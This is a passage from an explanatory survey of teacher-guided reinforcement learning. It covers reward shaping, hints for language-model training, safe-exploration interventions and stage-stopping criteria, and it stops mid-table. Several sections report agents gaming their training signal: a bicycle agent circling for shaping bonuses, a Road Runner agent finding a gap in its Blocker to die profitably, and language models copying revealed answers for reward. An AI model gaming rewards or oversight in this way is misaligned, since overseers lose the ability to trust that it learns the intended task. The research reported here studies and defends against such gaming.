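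- Mistake correcting has the student announce its next action, and the teacher speaks up only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement, by predicting the action from the student's past behaviour.

They measured the importance of a state s by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

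Here Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in state s. In Pac-Man, for example, two moves might lead to 1,500 and 1,490 more points, which gives an importance of 10. If a ghost is about to catch the player and the wrong move ends the game, the importance might be 1,500.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which was usually a little better than early advising. Early advising helped one type of student a great deal but did not significantly help another. For some students, predictive advising worked as well as mistake correcting, even though the teacher predicted only 79% of actions correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to early advising because the other three rules need a threshold for importance, and Torrey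 and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best.

They also had a weak teacher advise a stronger student. The teacher's description of the game limited it to about 2,600 points on average, while the student's better description allowed about 3,800. Advice aimed at actual or predicted mistakes still sped up the student's learning, and the student eventually outscored its teacher. The other two rules made no significant difference. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teachers helped less.

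The student's settings also affect how much it gains from advice. A student that begins with optimistic estimates of untried actions will try those before repeating the action the teacher advised. Torrey and Taylor therefore used pessimistic starting estimates.

### Paying the student along the way

A bonus for progress changes the reward, so the best policy for the new reward may not be the best one for the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

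In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions loses 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal scores −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If the teacher adds 3 points for each move to the right between positions, the straight ride scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving right and back again now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the student can repeat this forever. After 107 round trips, it has more points than the straight ride earns.

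The teacher can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each move to the left. The agent then loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before there was a bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The teacher gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

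F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the student receives R + F instead of R. This is potential-based shaping. According to the theorem, the optimal policies under R + F are exactly the optimal policies under R, even if the potential is a poor guide to the task.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses in a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

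The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum is therefore γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that γ^T × Φ(s_T) vanishes in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, and that Φ(s₀) does not depend on the policy. Every policy's total from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the bicycle example, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. The bonus adds 9 − 0 = 9 points to the score of any ride from the first position to the goal, however many detours it includes.

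When rollouts end, the potential should also be 0 in every state that ends one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this usual remedy for the leftover Φ(s_T), which can otherwise make a worse exit look better. Suppose a task has no discounting and two exits, one with reward 1 and potential 0, and the other with reward 0 and potential 5. The leftover Φ(s_T) makes the second exit look better. The bicycle example works without this condition because every completed ride ends at the same goal.

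*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the bonuses around a loop need not cancel when rewards are discounted. If the goal has potential 0, every other state has potential −10, and γ is 0.9, each move that doesn't reach the goal earns a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1. A student that circles forever therefore collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A student that steps straight into the goal also gets 0 + 10 = 10, so circling gains nothing.

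Ng and colleagues also proved that if the teacher knows nothing about a task's transitions and rewards, only potential-based bonuses are sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the teacher needs to know something about the task to be confident of that.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed still depends on the choice of potential. A potential that rises towards a dead end will draw the student into it, and the student must then learn to get out. By contrast, a restriction that allowed only actions leading into the dead end would keep the student there permanently.

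Ideally, the potential would be the task's optimal value function. The best action in each state would then have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the student could choose well by looking one step ahead. A teacher that had this function would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid where each move gives a reward of -1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, Klassen describes using the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. The teacher can also improve its estimate during training, because the theorem has been extended to potentials that change over time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* uses this extension to refine potentials from a model trained on images and text.

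Giving a bonus for particular actions is more complicated. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the student has to correct for the potential when choosing what to do. Otherwise, it may prefer an action merely because of the bonus.

### Revealing the start of a solution

A good potential is hard to define for a mathematics problem, because it is difficult to say how close half a page of reasoning is to the answer. But the teacher often has a written solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used the openings of such solutions to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. They prepared each problem as follows:

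1. Cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Have the untrained model continue from each opening, and keep the shortest one from which it reaches the correct answer at least once.
3. If none of them works, take a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Make a guided version of the problem by adding the opening and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.

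The model then trained with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. Each problem kept the same opening throughout training. Qu and colleagues kept the openings short because a long one solves much of the problem, and what the model learns from finishing the rest may not help it solve problems without an opening.

The same danger arose in the corridor, but Qu and colleagues argue that a language model can escape it more easily. Guided problems teach the model to finish from a promising point, so on unguided problems it only has to reach a similar point. The model also tends to revisit and question earlier steps, so its guided rollouts include reasoning that belongs near the start of the problem.

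They tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. The model then did better on the guided problems and worse on the unguided ones, as the explanation predicts. The instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, so the test is only suggestive.

The model learns only from its own continuations. Training doesn't make it more likely to write the opening itself unless it finds similar steps on its own. Qu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions, which differ in style from the model's usual reasoning. Long training made the model memorize the solutions and left little variety in its outputs for exploration. When they stopped early, the model could not write reliably in either style.

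The fine-tuned model solved the hard problems in 2.0% of attempts, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 33.9% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while the untrained model scored 48.1%. A milder version, in which the model imitated the opening followed by one of its own correct continuations, scored 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on the AIME. Using the reference solutions to set the initial policy was therefore harmful, although including them in the prompt had helped.

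The main results are percentages and include scores on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is generally harder than AIME. Pass@1 is the average pass rate, and pass@16 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
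| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and easy, with guidance | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |

Qu and colleagues highlight a pass@1 of 58% on AIME 2025, against 48% for the untrained model. The training mixture for that result included easy problems. A model trained on the same mixture without guidance scored 57.2%, so guidance accounts for only 1.6 of the 10.6 points, or about half a problem on the 30-problem exam. Other results are stronger evidence for guidance. When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance added 9.6 points to pass@16 on those problems and 6.8 points to pass@1 on HMMT. Guidance also largely prevented the drop in performance on hard problems that came from mixing in easy ones.

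The hard problems were not quite impossible for the model before training. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a better than even chance of failing it 128 times in a row, and ordinary reinforcement learning without hints raised pass@1 on the set from 0.6% to 13.6%. The model also trained on these problems, so only the two competitions test how well it handles new ones.

### Giving an idea instead of a step

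*A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the textual hints that developers use when a program can check the answers. Some hints are specific to one problem. The survey divides these into trajectories, which are whole or partial solutions like the openings in POPE, and scaffolds, which include general ideas, sub-questions and criticism. Other hints come from a store that serves many problems, such as a collection of worked examples or skills. The system may update this store during training or leave it fixed.

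Zhang and colleagues consider trajectories effective when the model almost never finds a successful path, but warn that it may learn to imitate the text without learning the reasoning behind it. Scaffolds give the model more freedom to find its own path, though they can be too vague to help. A shared store reduces the work of writing hints because each hint can serve many problems, but an error in the store can also affect many problems. Many systems keep using the store after training, and in those systems its contents are no longer hints in the sense of help that is later withdrawn from the student.

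*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares four kinds of hint, from least to most revealing: a general cue, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of why the answer is correct, and the answer itself. Test accuracy was highest with the general cue and fell with each more revealing hint. When the model saw the answer, it often learned to copy it, which earned the reward in training but was useless afterwards.

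NuRL has the student write its own hints. Before training, the student is given each problem with its answer, explains why the answer is right, and then condenses the explanation into a hint that doesn't give the answer away. Training begins with ordinary GRPO. Once that stops improving the student, NuRL responds to any problem on which every rollout fails by running a new group with the hint added to all but one rollout. Leaving one without it makes it less likely that the whole group succeeds, which would again give no training signal.

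Across six benchmarks, this improved the average scores of three models by 0.8 to 1.8 points over GRPO alone. With cues from a stronger model, the largest gain was 3.4 points. Unnecessary cues could lower scores, however. One small model scored 56.9% on a mathematics test after ordinary GRPO, 58.0% with cues for only the problems it failed completely, and 53.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it cues on every problem.

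*HINT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared general advice with solution openings. A 72-billion-parameter teacher wrote strategic hints for a 7-billion-parameter student, which received them only when all its rollouts on a problem failed. The student averaged 41.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 40.0% for GRPO without hints and 40.2%, 38.9% and 38.5% for three methods that use solution openings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of those three methods to a mismatch between the reference text and the student's own writing. They argue that the mismatch produces large updates, and that much of the signal is lost when the training algorithm limits them.

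This comparison doesn't settle the matter against POPE, because it didn't test POPE. One of the three methods it did test always revealed the first half of a solution, while POPE looks for the shortest useful opening. The training problems were also easier, in that the teacher model had solved each of them in all four attempts. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues gave the student partial solutions whenever it failed. Its training reward rose quickly while its test accuracy stalled at a low level, so a rising reward is poor evidence that the student is learning from the hints.

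A hint can also include too many general principles. In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model solve each problem and list the mathematical principles that the solution needed. A further check removed anything that gave away the specific solution. They then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics benchmarks before training it themselves. It averaged 60.5% without hints, 61.0% with all the principles (about six per problem), and 63.9% with a selection of two or three per problem.

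Finding that selection is harder than dropping whichever principles seem useless. If two principles state the same theorem in different words, the model can do without either one but not without both. When Yu and colleagues removed several principles together that had each seemed better left out, the result was worse than the average of the single removals in roughly 40% to 60% of cases. They therefore discarded only the clearest candidates for removal and tested combinations of the rest. They estimated each success rate from 256 attempts, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5. Picking the best of many such estimates favours lucky ones, so part of the 63.9% may be due to chance.

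After training with selected principles on hard problems, the model averaged 70.1% without hints and 74.2% with them. The score without hints was 9.6 points above the starting model's, but that gain includes whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have contributed. Yu and colleagues also found that the success rate often jumps once a hint includes a short key passage and rises little after that. This supports POPE's search for the shortest useful opening, although the two methods reveal different things.

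### Matching the hint to what the teacher knows

A teacher should remove actions only if it is certain the student doesn't need them. If it has only a rough idea of which states are close to the goal, potential-based reward shaping is safer, because an error slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. A program that can already perform the task can give action advice, preferably where a mistake would have serious consequences. The program and the student must share a set of actions, but they can represent the task differently.

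For language models, the choice of hint depends largely on what comes with the problems. Many mathematics problems already have human-written solutions, so a teacher can use the opening of a solution as a hint, and the main remaining work is finding the right length. Qu and colleagues contrast these solutions with long reasoning in the style of a language model, which they consider prohibitively expensive to obtain from people. If the teacher has only the final answer, the student can write its own cue, as long as it can explain the answer after seeing it. A stronger model may write a better cue, but if no available model can solve or explain a problem, a human solution may be the only source of a reliable hint.

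Searching for a good hint also takes compute. Measuring a model with no principles, with all six, and with each one missing in turn takes eight sets of 256 attempts, or 2,048 rollouts per problem, before testing any further combinations. If the model needs 50 successes to learn a problem, it needs about 50,000 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.001. A hint that raises the pass rate to 0.2 reduces this to 250, so even a long search is worthwhile if what the model learns carries over to the problem without the hint. At an unaided pass rate of 0.1, the model needs only about 500 rollouts, and the search would take about four times as many rollouts as letting it practise without a hint.

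## Stepping in to prevent harm during training

A wrong hint usually just slows the student down. On a real robot, the student's own trial and error can do more serious harm, because it learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. A teacher can prevent this by letting the student choose its own actions and taking over just before an accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares this to helping a child learn to ride a bicycle. The parent fits training wheels, later follows the child ready to catch them, and finally relies on knee and elbow pads. The teacher needs a way to get the student out of danger, but just as the parent doesn't need to know how to ride, the teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task or know what earns the student a reward.

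### A limit on accidents

Turchetta and colleagues describe the task as a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a limit on how often something bad may happen. In their version, some states are unsafe, and entering one ends the rollout. The student looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

expected number of visits to unsafe states per rollout ≤ κ

Since a rollout can include at most one such visit, the left-hand side is the probability of an accident. If κ is 0.05, a policy that earns 100 points but crashes in 10% of rollouts exceeds the limit, so the student should prefer one that earns 60 points and crashes in 2%.

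An intervention consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for where the teacher puts a student that enters one. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the trigger states might be the holes and every cell next to one, and the rule might be to return the student to the start. The teacher uses the same intervention throughout a stage.

Each intervention turns the task into a different constrained MDP. Transitions and rewards change only in the trigger states, where the teacher moves the student regardless of the student's action and the reward for that step is 0. A second constraint caps the expected number of rescues per rollout at a tolerance τ.

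Turchetta and colleagues prove two results about this arrangement. The first is that the student can't have an accident during training, whatever it tries, if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single move leads from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one. The student then always reaches a trigger state before it can reach an unsafe state, and the teacher removes the student from there.

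The second result is that if rescues never fail, a policy that keeps within the tolerance will have an accident in at most a fraction τ of its rollouts after the teacher has gone. A rollout is the same with and without the teacher until the first rescue, so an unaided student enters a trigger state in at most a fraction τ of rollouts, and at worst all of those end in an accident. If rescues sometimes fail, the maximum fraction becomes τ plus the limit on accidents during training.

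Both results hold only if someone supplies interventions that completely surround the dangerous states. Turchetta and colleagues mention aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as systems that come close to this. The second result also applies only to a student that has learned to stay within its limits, and a student may not learn this in the time available.

### Learning which rescue to use next

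Any sequence of such interventions keeps the student safe, so the teacher can choose the sequence that helps it learn most. The teacher finds this sequence by training one student after another:

1. Choose a sequence of interventions. For each switch, set a minimum reward and a maximum rate of rescues that the student must reach first.
2. Train a new student under this curriculum.
3. Measure the finished student's reward in the original task, without interventions.
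4. Use all the results so far to choose the next curriculum.

A curriculum with K switches has K + 1 interventions and 2K thresholds, for a total of 3K + 1 parameters. That is few enough for Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and next tries values whose results look promising or uncertain. Step 3 exposes finished students to real danger, and the counts of training accidents below exclude accidents in that step.

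The first experiment used a slippery 10-by-10 frozen lake, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two "soft" interventions, with a tolerance of 0.1, returned the student to its position one step earlier when it was one or two cells from a hole. A "hard" intervention, with a tolerance of 0, returned it to the start. The teacher practised on 30 students, and then each method trained ten new students for 110,000 steps each. The results are averages over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

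| Teacher | Success without the teacher | Training accidents per student |
|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft, one cell away | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft, two cells away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard | 0% | 0 |
| Learning progress | 57.4% | 0 |
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |

The learned curriculum started with a soft intervention, which let the student find the goal, and then switched to the hard one. A student trained under the hard intervention alone never explored far enough to reach the goal. The learning-progress teacher, which Matiisen and colleagues had proposed, had to try out the interventions afresh with every student. The comparison favors the learned curriculum, which had already used 3.3 million steps of other students' training.

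In the second experiment, the student landed a simulated spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground that it couldn't sense. One intervention kept the spacecraft inside a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other kept it inside a wide one. After trying 14 curricula on ten students each, the teacher learned to start with the narrow funnel and then switch to the wide one. This reduced training failures from 1,229 per student to 1.6. The remaining failures occurred because these interventions did not fully meet the conditions for safety.

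After training, the students with a teacher landed successfully in 88.4% of attempts and failed in 10.5%, compared with 90.1% and 7.9% for students trained without one. The teacher made training far safer, but the resulting policy was no safer. The same curriculum worked about as well for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network, so a teacher may not need a new curriculum for each kind of student.

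### A person who blocks actions

If nobody can write down which states are dangerous, a person can watch the student and judge each action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the student. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over permanently. They set its threshold to avoid missing a catastrophe, even if it sometimes blocked a safe action.

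The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the students still learned to play well. Without oversight, students caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the student replay part of that level, where it scored more than on the next one. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the student learned to wait for the coyote to kill it in the top right-hand corner, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A student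 that benefits from a gap in its supervision will tend to find it, so a Blocker's accuracy on past examples is a poor predictor of its later reliability.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the student had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Examples are therefore quickest to collect early in training, before the student learns to avoid the danger, but dangers that appear only late in a task still take a long time to collect. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

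Recent work on robots automates more of the supervisor's job. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a program to choose between leaving the student in control, steering it back towards a recorded demonstration, and running a scripted controller. They tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. The human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method in which an operator makes the corrections, and the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. The 0.77% doesn't include the program's own interventions, and a person still stood by to prevent harm. Much of the gain may also come from saving time, since *UniIntervene* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the system, concludes that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure.

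### The student that is always rescued

When a teacher rescues the student from a mistake, the student doesn't experience the consequence and may never learn to avoid the mistake. In the earlier grid of two rows and three columns, the goal is the top right-hand cell, entering it gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The student starts in the top left-hand cell, and the top middle cell is deadly. The safe route is down, right, right and up. It takes four moves and has a discounted return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

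Suppose that the teacher catches the student whenever it steps into the deadly cell and sets it down in the cell below. The student can now step right, get caught, and then go right and up. This takes three moves and is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the rescue has become a shortcut. If the teacher charges for each rescue, the best policy depends on the price:

| Cost per rescue | First move | Return with the teacher | Return without the teacher |
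|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right, into the deadly cell | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Right, into the deadly cell | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Down | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A student that receives no penalty for being rescued does best in training but dies on its first move once the teacher leaves. Any penalty above 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081 teaches the student to go around instead of taking the shortcut, and it learns this without an accident. The learning method that Turchetta and colleagues used sets the penalty automatically, by raising it while the student's rescues exceed a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the student could still take the shortcut in one rollout out of ten, and each of those would be fatal without the teacher.

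The teacher could also put the student back in the top left cell, so that the rescue wastes a move. That would be enough here, but not on slippery ground, where the student might accept an occasional wasted move for a shorter path along the edge. The soft interventions on the frozen lake had this weakness, and students trained under them stopped improving because they could recover from mistakes that would later be fatal.

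*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to train a student behind a "shield", a program that replaces unsafe actions. In one, the student gets the ordinary reward for the replacement action and so "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", which is acceptable only if the shield stays on after training.

Penalising the student for blocked actions doesn't always work either. In one experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student played Snake against an opponent and lost 100 points for each blocked action, the same as for losing the game. When the researchers removed the shield, a student trained without one outperformed every student trained with one. In Pong, the student that Saunders and colleagues penalised still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games after mastering the game. The attempts stopped when the researchers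 froze its learning and made it always take its preferred action. While it was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so it seems to have kept forgetting the danger.

A penalty for rescues also can't replace a reward for the task. In the grid, a student trained only to avoid rescues could stay in the first cell forever. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, observed this in a simulated lander that a supervisor stopped when it descended too fast near the ground. A student that learned only from these stops avoided the ground altogether. When they also penalised it for departing from an earlier, imperfect landing policy, it learned to land.

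### Keeping the rescuer or testing without it

One solution is to keep the protection in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a student can train behind a permanent safety filter and still reach the best safe policy. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps its filter on after training, so the student's reward needs no term for safety. This solution doesn't work when the protection exists only in the laboratory, such as a motion-capture system that prevents collisions.

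According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), suddenly removing a shield that blocks unsafe actions leaves the student too reliant on it. The paper instead applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, much as a teacher can gradually withdraw other hints. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) adjusts the threshold for intervening according to the student's recent safety. Both methods allow some accidents so that the student can experience the consequences.

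Rescued rollouts give little information about how the student would do alone. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove a bound on the difference between a student's expected return with and without rescues:

difference ≤ 2 × r_max × β / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward per step, and β is the discounted share of time that the student, without help, would spend outside the region where the teacher does not intervene. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%, and nobody can observe β while the teacher is active.

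Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also tested their students with the rescuer switched off. During training, they gradually enlarged the region where the student acted alone, and the student imitated the rescuer only when a rescue had succeeded. On three simulated walking robots, their method caused 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than a standard method. When they included falls from training the rescuer, these factors shrank to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. Without the rescuer, the student on the second robot still earned far more reward than the standard method (3,124 against 299) and fell less often (90 times against 939). The student on the third robot still depended on the rescuer and earned less reward without it.

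Lin and colleagues build such tests into training. Periodically, their program withholds automatic help for a set number of steps and checks whether the student follows a demonstrated path far enough without straying. Several passes in a row lengthen the next unaided period, and a safety failure shortens it. A person can still step in during these tests.

A curriculum can also reduce danger without any rescues. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents a curriculum that starts with tasks on which the student incurs little safety cost, then favours those with high reward, and finally moves towards the target tasks. In a maze with hazards, earlier methods placed practice goals on the hazards because the hazards were on the way to the target. The safer curriculum mostly led the student around them. It produced the fewest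 safety violations of the curriculum methods compared, but the student could still enter a hazard because nothing intervened to stop it.

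## Deciding when a stage is finished

However a teacher arranges the tasks, it has to decide when the student should move from one to the next. Narvekar and colleagues observe that training on a stage typically stops once performance has converged, but convergence is hard to recognise. Teachers mainly use four stopping criteria:

| Criterion | What the teacher must observe | When it stops too early | When it stops too late |
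|---|---|---|---|
| Values stop changing | Every state's value before and after an update | The updates are small, but many remain | The tolerance is finer than the task needs |
| Success threshold | The results of test rollouts | A weak student is lucky | The student can't reach the threshold |
| Learning progress near zero | Scores over a period of time | Learning has paused or not yet begun | Noise looks like progress |
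| Fixed budget | The number of steps or rollouts | The student is slow | The student is quick |

Many teachers combine a reward threshold with a step limit. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for curricula, lets a stage end after a set number of steps, episodes or tasks, at a reward threshold, or on a combination of these. One of the methods tested in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ends a stage when the reward reaches 0.8. On several tasks, it also ends the stage after 100,000 steps if the reward hasn't reached 0.8 by then. Without the step limit, a student that never reached 0.8 would never leave the stage.

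### When the values stop changing

A student that uses value iteration can stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a tolerance ε, but a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. For example, if a single state gives a reward of 0.01 on every step forever and γ = 0.99, its true value is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If the student's estimate starts at 0, the first sweep raises it to 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the student then stops with an error of 0.99.

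To find the largest possible error, let V be the values before the last sweep, V′ the values after it, and V* the optimal values. The distance ‖V − V*‖ is the largest difference in any state. Since γ discounts the old values in each update, a sweep multiplies the distance to V* by at most γ:

‖V′ − V*‖ ≤ γ‖V − V*‖

The distance from V to V* is at most the distance from V to V′ plus the distance from V′ to V*. The first of these is at most ε, which gives

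‖V′ − V*‖ ≤ γε + γ‖V′ − V*‖

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the standard bound:

‖V′ − V*‖ ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which equals the error in the example. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the student needs a tolerance of about 0.0001, and it then takes 459 sweeps instead of one.

On many tasks the bound is much larger than the actual error. In the grid of two rows and three columns, the third sweep changed one value by 0.81. With γ = 0.9, this gives a bound of 7.29, even though every value was already correct.

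An error also matters only if it changes which action looks best. Suppose the student can either take a final reward of 0.5 or move to the state that gives a reward of 0.01 at every step forever. With a tolerance of 0.01, value iteration stops after two sweeps, when moving appears to be worth about 0.02. The student therefore takes the 0.5, although moving is really worth 0.99.

The bound gives no guarantee when the discount factor γ is 1, because it would require dividing by zero. Yang and Maggioni use γ = 1 in their maze tasks.

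### A tolerance for each level

Yang and Maggioni break a hard task into levels. One action at a higher level, such as walking to a door, stands for a whole policy at the level below. The student solves the highest level first, translates the solution into the actions of the next level down, improves it there, and continues down to the original task. Each level l has its own tolerance ε_l, which is usually looser at the higher levels because they only need to provide rough guidance.

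Their Theorem 10 limits the number of sweeps. It assumes that value iteration converges to a single optimal policy at every level and that the optimal values at level l differ from those at the level above by less than δ_l. It also assumes that translating a nearly optimal policy down to level l changes its values by at most a fixed amount, here called r_l. "Nearly optimal" means within half the upper level's tolerance. The student therefore starts level l with an error of at most

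ε_(l+1)/2 + δ_l + r_l

Let N_l be the number of sweeps that is certain to reduce this error below ε_l/2. By the theorem, the student needs at most N_l + 1 sweeps at level l. The extra sweep triggers the stopping rule, because values that are within ε_l/2 of the optimum both before and after a sweep can't have changed by more than ε_l.

A task with γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.02 and a starting error of 10 takes at most 67 sweeps to solve directly. If an upper level is added whose actions each last ten steps, its discount factor is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With the same starting error and a tolerance of 0.2, the upper level takes at most 6 sweeps. If δ and r add up to 1, the lower level starts with an error of at most 1.1 and takes at most 46 sweeps, so the two levels together take at most 52 sweeps.

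Tightening the upper tolerance to 0.02 adds two sweeps at the upper level and saves one at the lower level, so the looser tolerance takes one fewer sweep in total. But if δ and r add up to only 0.1, the total is 36 sweeps with the looser tolerance and 32 with the tighter one. A loose tolerance helps when the levels match so poorly that most of the extra accuracy would be lost in moving from the upper level to the lower one. These totals exclude the work of constructing the upper level.

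The stopping rule alone doesn't guarantee the accuracy that the theorem assumes. The proof uses the upper level's values after N + 1 sweeps, when they are certain to be within ε/2 of the optimum. The rule may stop the student sooner, and then the only guarantee is the standard bound. That bound is no larger than ε/2 only if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 1/2, or γ ≤ 1/3

In the example of the state that gives a reward of 0.01 forever, the student stopped with an error of 0.99, whereas the theorem would assume an error of at most 0.005. The limit on sweeps still holds at the highest level, but the levels below may start with a larger error than the theorem assumes and so need more sweeps.

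Higher levels come closer to meeting the condition because longer actions have smaller discount factors. With γ = 0.99 in the original task, every action at the upper level would have to last at least 110 steps to meet it. Yang and Maggioni's traffic tasks use γ = 0.999, which raises the minimum to 1,099 steps, even though the grid is only 15 by 8 cells.

One remedy is to run all N + 1 sweeps, but the teacher must know an upper bound on the starting error. Another is to stop when the change falls to ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). With γ = 0.99, this threshold is ε/198, and reaching it can take about 526 more sweeps than reaching ε.

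In practice, Yang and Maggioni's algorithm also limits the number of sweeps. It then checks that the average value of the starting states is high enough and that rollouts are not too long. Value iteration at lower levels can correct errors made at an upper level. In one maze task, Yang and Maggioni deliberately left the top level with an incomplete set of actions, and the student still found the best policy with less work than ordinary value iteration.

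### Passing a test by luck

A success threshold requires only test rollouts, so it also suits tasks whose transition probabilities nobody knows. The difficulty is that a short test is unreliable. Suppose that the student needs a 90% success rate to move on and the teacher tests it on 20 rollouts, of which 18 must succeed. A student with a true success rate of 80% gets 18, 19 or 20 right with probability

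190 × 0.8^18 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8^19 × 0.2 + 0.8^20 = 0.137 + 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.206

It therefore passes about 21% of the time. If it fails, the teacher lets it practise and tests it again. Even if it never improves, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.794^10, or about 90%. Longer tests with the same 90% pass mark are much more reliable:

| Rollouts per test | 80% student passes one test | 80% student passes at least one of ten | 95% student passes one test |
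|---|---|---|---|
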